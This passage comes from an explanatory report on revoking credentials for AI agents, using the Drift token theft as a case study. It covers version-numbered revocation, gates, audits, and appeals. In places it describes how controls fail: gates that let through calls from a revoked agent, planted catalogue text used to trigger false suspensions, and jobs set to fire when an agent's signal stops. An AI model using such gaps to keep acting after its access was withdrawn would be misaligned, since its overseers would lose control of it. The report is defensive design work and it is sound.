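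Salesloft had revoked access only where it had evidence of theft. This limits disruption and is reasonable when each token is held in a separate system. But Drift's own systems held tokens for several services, and someone had broken into those systems. The risk had changed for all of Drift's tokens, even though the first evidence of misuse concerned only Salesforce.

The stolen records contained further credentials. Larsen and colleagues concluded that the intruder's main aim was to find credentials such as passwords, keys for Amazon's cloud and access tokens for the data service Snowflake. At Cloudflare, customers had sometimes pasted keys or logs into support requests. Revoking Drift's tokens did not revoke these other credentials.

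The delegation graph from the proofs about revocation wouldn't have revealed this risk. Drift had never granted anyone permission to use a customer's cloud key, so the graph would have no arrow from Drift to that key, and a cascading revocation would not revoke it. Cloudflare had to search the stolen text for keys, using programs its staff wrote to find strings with a key's format or the unusual randomness that keys tend to have.

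Five days after Salesloft revoked the tokens, Cloudflare also disabled Drift's user account, revoked the client ID and secrets, and removed Salesloft's software from its own systems, in case the intruder could still get in through an old session or reuse something already stolen. Cloudflare's account of the timing is slightly inconsistent. In its summary, it describes an immediate company-wide response to the notice on 23 August, but in its timeline it dates the broader response, including these steps, to 25 August. It adds in the timeline that it had promptly carried out the vendors' recommended measures in between.

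Late notice also extended the exposure. Salesloft published a statement on its website on 20 August, but Cloudflare had no reason to think the statement concerned its own systems and received no direct notice until 23 August. Cloudflare's customers heard on 2 September, 16 days after the main theft. Before then, a customer whose Amazon key was in an old support request might not have known to replace it.

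### Where revocation was quick

Google's response to the stolen e-mail tokens was much faster than the response to the original break-in. Its researchers confirmed the theft on 28 August. Their update of the same date reported that Google had identified the affected users, revoked the tokens and disabled the connection between Drift and Google Workspace. Google was already notifying the administrators of the affected accounts.

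Google could act quickly and without anyone else's cooperation because it had confirmed the theft itself, could identify the tokens it had granted to Drift Email, and controlled the service that accepted them. It disabled the whole connection, so it didn't have to decide which remaining uses were safe. Companies that relied on the connection lost it during the investigation.

Cloudflare could also replace each of its 104 API tokens as soon as its staff found it, because Cloudflare had issued them. The company saw no suspicious activity involving the tokens. If its staff found a customer's Amazon key in the same data, Cloudflare could warn the customer but couldn't revoke the key.

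Both companies revoked the tokens quickly once they discovered the intrusion. By then, the intruder had held Cloudflare's tokens for 9 to 12 days and Google's for at least 19. Both accounts come from the companies themselves, and neither includes a test like Leon's of how long the old tokens kept working.

Cloudflare's timeline includes one failed attempt to use a credential. On 9 August, three days before entering Cloudflare's Salesforce account, the intruder tried a Cloudflare customer's API token, and Cloudflare's service rejected it as invalid. The customer may have revoked the token earlier, but it may equally have expired or never worked. If the customer did revoke it, an ordinary, unreported revocation blocked the attempt.

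### Why these cases give no failure rate

These cases became public because of a leak, a shooting and a large theft. If the unit had restricted Teixeira's access in September 2022, the only record might have been an entry in his file. Successful revocations are routine administration, and few organisations have a reason to publish them.

Suppose one company tries to revoke access 10,000 times a year and another tries ten times, and each fails three times with serious consequences. Their failure rates are 0.03% and 30%, but someone who reads only the incident reports will find three failures at each and may conclude that the companies are equally careless.

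The Inspector General also doesn't say how many airmen had memos like Teixeira's and leaked nothing, and O'Leary doesn't say how many accounts OpenAI banned for similar reasons. Without these figures, it's impossible to estimate how many harmless people a stricter rule would have affected. Investigators also know the outcome when they select the warning signs, which makes an odd question at a briefing look more significant than it did at the time.

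A single break-in exposed the 700 organisations in the Drift case because they all depended on tokens held by one company. The case therefore does not amount to 700 separate failures of revocation.

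## How to build and test revocation that works

When Salesloft revoked Drift's Salesforce tokens, the Drift Email tokens kept working for another eight days. A company can close such a gap by making every credential depend on one version number. Suppose the invented company gives its purchasing agent the number 7 and puts that number on every token, queued order and scheduled job that relies on the agent's authority. The risk register can then revoke them all by changing the agent's number to 8, because the gates reject anything still marked 7.

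Zhu and Wang use this kind of number to retire a source of authority. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) also uses it when an agent loses only part of its authority. In one example, a trading agent gets approval for an order under version 41, and the order waits in a queue. New evidence then lowers the agent's trading limit, the version becomes 42, and the gate refuses the queued order, although nobody has edited a policy. Shajari tested the design only on trading, with a simulated broker.

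### The algorithm

```
WHEN the risk status of agent A changes              (risk register)
    in one indivisible step:
        set A's rights and lifecycle state from the new status
        if either has changed, add 1 to A's version number
        copy the list of everything that can act for A
    send the new number to every gate until each gate confirms
        that it refuses the old one
    for each queued job, child agent, schedule and stored key listed:
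        close it, then record "closed", "still open" or "unknown"
    report "complete" only if every gate has confirmed
        and every item is closed

WHEN agent A asks for a credential                   (token service)
    refuse unless A is active
    issue one for five minutes, marked with the version number of A
        and of every agent that passed the permission to A

WHEN a request reaches its commit point              (each gate)
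    in one indivisible step:
        refuse if the gate's copy of the register is too old
        refuse if any version number on the request is out of date
        refuse if the action is outside A's current rights
        otherwise carry out the action and log it
    if no answer comes back, record "unknown", not "failed"
```

A version number works better than a yes/no mark, which is simpler but fails when the agent returns to work. Suppose an order from 09:50 is still in the queue when the company suspends the agent at 10:00 and reinstates it at 10:20. With a yes/no mark, the order goes through at 10:30 because the agent is in good standing again. With version numbers, the suspension changes 7 to 8 and the reinstatement changes 8 to 9, so the gate still refuses the order, which carries 7. The number changes only when the agent's rights or state change, as in Shajari's design. If it also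 changed with the risk level, a move from low to medium risk that removed no rights would cancel every order in the queue.

The numbers also work for shared agents. If the purchasing agent's number changes, the gate refuses payments that agent requested through the payment agent but still allows payments for the stock agent. This meets the requirement in *VERA*, by Liu and colleagues, that an agent with another valid source of authority stay active. If the payment agent itself is high-risk, its own number changes and both kinds of payment stop.

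The check and the action have to be one step. Otherwise, as *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (2026) points out, a change can occur between them.

### Why the register waits for the gates

Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, set up two receivers that each passed revocations on to four gates, then blocked the link between one receiver and its gates. That receiver stored the revocation and reported success, but its gates let through all 112 calls sent to them, out of 225 in total. The result was identical in all 60 repetitions. The researchers had assigned about half the calls to those gates, so the share let through doesn't indicate how often such faults occur.

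They also tested a live AI agent. With the link blocked, the agent made 344 further calls and changed files or database records 145 times. When the revocation reached every gate, the gates refused all 31 of the agent's further calls.

Nothing triggers a retry in such a system, since the sender has recorded the message as delivered. The register in the pseudocode therefore keeps sending until each gate confirms that it refuses the old number.

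*Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes credentials that let child agents work only while their parent keeps proving that it is running. Stopping the parent can therefore stop the whole family of agents within a known time. But *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that someone can configure a program to start a task when an agent's regular signal stops. The company has to disable any such task before stopping the agent.

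An ordinary API key cannot carry a version number. The company can either keep the key behind its own gate, so that the agent never holds it, or delete it at the provider and wait for the deletion to take effect.

### The purchasing agent's new exposure window

Suppose the register sends every gate a signed copy of the current numbers every few seconds, and gates refuse orders and payments when their copy is more than ten seconds old. A gate that misses the change at 10:00 still stops allowing orders by 10:00:10. The last column assumes the monitor suspends the agent at 09:55 without waiting for the analyst.

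| Delay | Original system | New design, analyst decides | New design, monitor suspends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 35 min | 35 min | 35 min |
| Recording | 5 min | 5 min | 0 |
| Propagation | 5 min | 10 s | 10 s |
| Remaining credential life | 60 min | 0 | 0 |
| In-flight work at the supplier | 30 min | 30 min | 30 min |
| Total | 135 min | 70 min 10 s | 65 min 10 s |
| Most calls from 09:20 until refusal | 2,100 | 804 | 704 |

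The agent can make at most four calls after the flag, down from 1,300. Nearly all the remaining calls come before the flag, and better revocation cannot prevent those. The 30 minutes at the supplier also remain unless the supplier agrees to check the version number before acting on an order.

The 30-minute hold on orders described earlier would help with both. Combined with a suspension at 09:55, it would let only about five minutes' worth of orders reach suppliers. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) argues for stricter control of irreversible actions, such as a trade or an outgoing e-mail, than of drafts. The company could hold only large or non-refundable orders, which would delay much less legitimate work.

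### Expiry, local copies and outages

The design uses both short-lived credentials and active revocation because they fail in different ways. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* gives five minutes as an example of a token lifetime. Such a token expires even at a service that never checks version numbers, but the purchasing agent could make 100 calls there before it expires. The version check cuts off access sooner, but only if the gate performs it.

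A gate can check the register on every request, which slows each call, or rely on a local copy. *Provable Authority* (2026), a protocol proposal, allows either a live check or a signed status within an age limit that depends partly on the transaction's risk. For the purchasing agent, ten seconds is a reasonable limit for payments and orders, and five minutes for price lookups.

When the register is down, these limits also stop payments after ten seconds and price lookups after five minutes. Liu and colleagues don't recommend one policy for every system, since refusing everything can do more damage than a few unauthorised calls. Refusal seems right for payments, but it would cause considerable disruption, because a register that works 99.9% of the time is down for almost nine hours a year. The company could run a second copy of the register and let a named manager release urgent payments by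 hand, with a record of each one.

Whether to reduce rights or remove them depends on what has gone wrong. Shajari's trading agent can move from trading on its own to trading under lower limits, then to needing human approval for every trade, and then to only making recommendations. Reducing rights in steps works well when the evidence is weak or market conditions have changed, but badly when someone has stolen the agent's key, because the thief can use whatever rights remain.

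### Lifecycle states

Surapani and colleagues' four states give the risk register a fixed set of outcomes. In the invented company, they would work as follows:

| State | What the agent can do | What moves it to another state |
|---|---|---|
| Registered | Nothing yet | Its owner approves its tools and limits |
| Active | Act within its current rights | A flag, or the end of its job |
| Suspended | Nothing, but the company keeps its settings and memory | A reviewer reinstates or retires it |
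| Retired | Nothing, permanently | Nothing |

Registration produces the list that the algorithm later closes. Surapani and colleagues want the list to include the agent's owner, model, tools, memory stores and right to create other agents. They also want a new approval whenever the agent gains a tool or a tool's description changes. An agent that nobody registered may work through an employee's own permissions or a shared key, so the service can't identify which agent is calling. Strict paperwork worsens the problem by encouraging people to build agents in secret, so registering an agent has to be easier than avoiding registration.

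*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) notes that a revoked agent may keep its registration and its trusted connections to other systems. To retire an agent, a company should therefore not only suspend it but also remove it from every access list and transfer or shut down whatever the agent owns. For example, if a setting lets Google's cloud accept tokens from Microsoft's Entra, the company should delete that setting along with the agent, according to IT Brew's *How to decommission an AI agent*.

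Will Pocknell, a security director quoted there, recommends cleaning up almost "as if the agent never existed". This should apply to the agent's access but not to its records. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) advises companies to isolate what a faulty agent produced and trace where it went before deleting anything, because deletion can destroy the evidence of what happened.

### What current products do with a risk signal

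The details in this part come mostly from vendors' documentation and marketing, and none of them come from independent tests.

Okta's support article on Okta for AI Agents describes a manual kill switch. Policy violations and unusual behaviour don't trigger it. An administrator has to disable the agent's record, the linked application and the associated authorisation server. The agent then can't get new tokens, but existing ones work until they expire or the administrator revokes them.

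In a press release, however, Okta claims that it "can instantly revoke all access tokens" if an agent departs from its task. The press release and the support article may describe different features or product versions. A customer should rely on the support article until a test shows otherwise, because it explains exactly what an administrator has to do.

Microsoft's Entra can refuse an AI agent access based on its risk rating. According to Microsoft's guidance, it looks for agents that use unfamiliar resources, sign in unusually often or repeatedly fail to get access, and rates their risk as low, medium or high. A separate policy has to act on the rating, and Microsoft offers a template that blocks high-risk agents. The guidance also mentions a Microsoft-managed policy that does this automatically. According to another Microsoft guide, however, every token request from an agent succeeds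 by default unless a suitable policy is in place. A company therefore needs to check which policies are switched on.

PowerDMARC, another vendor, explains in a blog post that the policy works by refusing tokens and doesn't cover agents that act under a user's permissions. If the purchasing agent worked through the manager's login, the policy wouldn't block it even if the agent were rated high risk.

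*Law at the Speed of AI* reports that NVIDIA's OpenShell software issues new credentials whenever someone restarts an agent's sandbox, which invalidates the old ones. NVIDIA also claims that its Sentry hardware can quarantine an agent within milliseconds. Sentry acts when an agent tries to leave its permitted boundary, so a new risk rating from an analyst wouldn't necessarily trigger a quarantine.

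### The case against automatic revocation

Automatic revocation acts on false alarms as quickly as on real attacks. In the earlier example of 1,000 agent runs a week, a monitor with a 1.6% false-alarm rate would flag about 16 attacked runs and 16 harmless ones, so half of all suspensions would be errors. With a 20% false-alarm rate, about 93% of suspensions would be errors.

Stopping an agent can also do harm. The purchasing agent may be ordering a part a factory can't run without, or it may have cancelled an order with one supplier but not yet placed the replacement order.

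An attacker may want to trigger a suspension. Websites that lock an account after several wrong passwords have long had this problem, since anyone can lock another person's account by typing wrong passwords. A rival supplier could fill its catalogue page with text that looks like an attack, so that the monitor suspends the purchasing agent during a sale. Someone with a stolen token could cause the repeated access failures that Entra counts as a sign of risk. No published test appears to measure how well such attacks work against AI agents.

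These objections are strong against permanent removal but much weaker against a short suspension. Suppose a 20-minute suspension costs the company €200 in delays, and a hijacked agent would cost it €2,000 in the same time. If p is the chance that the flag is right, suspension is worthwhile when

p × 2,000 > (1 − p) × 200

or when p is above about 9%. A monitor that is right half the time easily meets this. One that is right 7% of the time, as with the 20% false-alarm rate, doesn't. For a system whose interruption could endanger people, the costs could be reversed, and the company would need much better evidence before stopping it.

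### Graded responses, notice and appeal

The company can match the response to the evidence:

| Risk status | Evidence | What the purchasing agent may do | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | One weak sign, or one that an outsider can produce without changing the agent's behaviour | Look up prices and draft orders for a person to approve | Within one working day |
| High | The agent's own orders are abnormal, or an unknown machine uses its key | Nothing | Begins within 15 minutes |
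| Confirmed misuse | A reviewer's finding | Nothing; the company replaces its keys and retires or rebuilds it | Complete |

The rival supplier's text would raise the agent only to medium risk, so purchasing would slow but continue. The attacker could still overwhelm the approver with requests, so the company should limit how many drafts one supplier's page can trigger.

For work that can't stop, *Safe AI Evaluation* recommends that a trusted replacement take over before the agent stops. If the stock agent takes over the purchasing list, it has to treat any order with an unknown outcome as bought. Zhou and Zhang show why with an example in which two agents each stay within a one-item limit but together buy two items.

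The agent's owner should be told at once why the agent was suspended, which rights are affected, when the review will take place and how to appeal. Suppliers need notice too, because the agent's orders may otherwise still bind the company. These rules matter more when the flag concerns an employee, since a mistake can damage a career. Someone other than the person who raised the flag should decide the appeal.

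Few published designs include a clear way to contest a decision. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) examined 63 public artifacts about agent systems, some of them research papers, and found only one that did. Another 28 included part of a process for contesting decisions. The systems may have appeal procedures that their makers haven't published.

There is also an economic argument for clear rules. Zhang and Xu (*Delegation Rights*, 2026) model online platforms that can exclude their users' agents. In their model, users and developers invest too little in agents if a platform can exclude them at will, and developers invest too little in safety if it never can. They favour letting a platform refuse only agents that fail verifiable requirements. Their simulations use illustrative numbers, and a company's own agents are a different case, but staff will similarly hesitate to depend on an agent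 that may become unavailable without explanation.

A reinstatement rule could require the following:

1. The reviewer records what caused the flag.
2. The company removes the cause, including any planted text in the agent's memory, summaries and saved plans.
3. Every item on the list is closed, or a named manager accepts responsibility for those whose outcome is unknown.
4. The agent gets a new version number and new credentials, and none of its old orders revive.
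5. It spends its first day at medium risk.

If nobody completes the review in time, the case should go to a more senior person. The suspension shouldn't lapse automatically, because an attacker could then wait for it to end.

### The audit procedure

Liu and colleagues divide a revocation into six stages: the issuer records it, queues a message, gets an acknowledgement, confirms that the receiver has stored the message, gets confirmation from every gate, and confirms that no further effects occur. They tried simpler rules on eight test cases, only one of which was a complete revocation. A rule that treated storage as completion wrongly passed the other seven, and one that waited for every gate's confirmation wrongly passed five. An audit therefore has to check directly for further effects.

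1. **List every path to an effect.** Start with the agent's registration, then ask the bank, the suppliers and the cloud providers for their own lists of active keys and connections. IT Brew's sources suggest reviewing an agent's last 60 days of activity, but that would miss a job that runs once a quarter.
2. **Prepare a test agent.** Give it the purchasing agent's tools and permissions, and a test supplier that accepts numbered orders for €1. Write down the paths, the time limits and the length of the test before it starts, so that nobody can adjust them to fit the results.
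3. **Flag the agent while it works.** Use the same monitor or risk register as for a real case. A tester who revokes the token directly skips the link most likely to be missing.
4. **Record the last successful effect.** Take the time from the supplier's order book, since a gate can report a refusal and still let an order through. Keep sending orders after the first refusal, for longer than the longest credential life and the longest queue put together.
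5. **Repeat with other kinds of work.** Include delegated payments, queued orders, a scheduled job, a stored key and a task that starts when the agent's signal stops.
6. **Repeat with faults.** Take the risk register offline, then restore it and cut off a single gate.
7. **Reinstate the agent.** Check that new work succeeds and old orders don't.
8. **Compare flags with live permissions.** Look for high-risk agents and people who still have a working token, session or account, and for working credentials that belong to nobody in the register.

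The test passes only if the flagged agent causes no new order or payment, by any path, more than ten seconds after the flag. Work under other authority must continue, except when the gates can't get a current copy of the register. A single late order or payment is a failure, even if the gate later confirms the revocation. If a service can't report what happened to an order, the result is "unknown", which isn't a pass.

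One successful run proves little. If the agent passes all 30 of 30 independent runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 10%, at the 95% confidence level. If it passes all 300 of 300, that upper limit falls to about 1%.

The company should keep the list of paths, the original flag, each gate's confirmation, the supplier's and bank's records, and the differences between their clocks. It should also keep the failed runs. Microsoft retains Entra's risk detections for up to 90 days, so an annual audit needs an exported copy.

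### An invented set of results

All the figures in this table are invented. Each test runs until 16:00, and the flag or fault begins at 14:00:00.

| Test | Last effect | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct orders | 14:00:06 | Within 10 s | Pass |
| Purchasing agent's payments through the payment agent | 14:00:09 | Within 10 s | Pass |
| Stock agent's payments through the payment agent | Continued to 16:00 | Must continue | Pass |
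| Orders in the company's own queue | None | Within 10 s | Pass |
| Order already at the supplier | Supplier can't say | Within 10 s | Unknown |
| Scheduled order | 14:45:00 | Within 10 s | Fail |
| Payment key in an engineer's script | Still working at 16:00 | Within 10 s | Fail |
| One gate cut off from the register | 14:00:10 | Within 10 s | Pass |
| Register offline, payments | 14:00:08 | Within 10 s | Pass |
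| Register offline, price lookups | 14:04:57 | Within 5 min | Pass |
| Old order after reinstatement | None | No effect | Pass |

The company fails the audit because one of its payment keys still worked two hours after the revocation began. A test of direct orders alone would have missed that key and given a revocation time of six seconds. The auditors found the key by comparing the bank's list with the company's. The company has to move it behind the gate or cancel it.

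The scheduled order went through because the scheduler had its own long-lived key with no version number. The company can change the scheduler to request a new credential each time it runs. The token service will refuse that request if the agent is suspended. The order at the supplier needs a contract term that provides a right to cancel or a duty to report what happened. The company should rerun the whole set of tests after these repairs and whenever the agent gains a tool.
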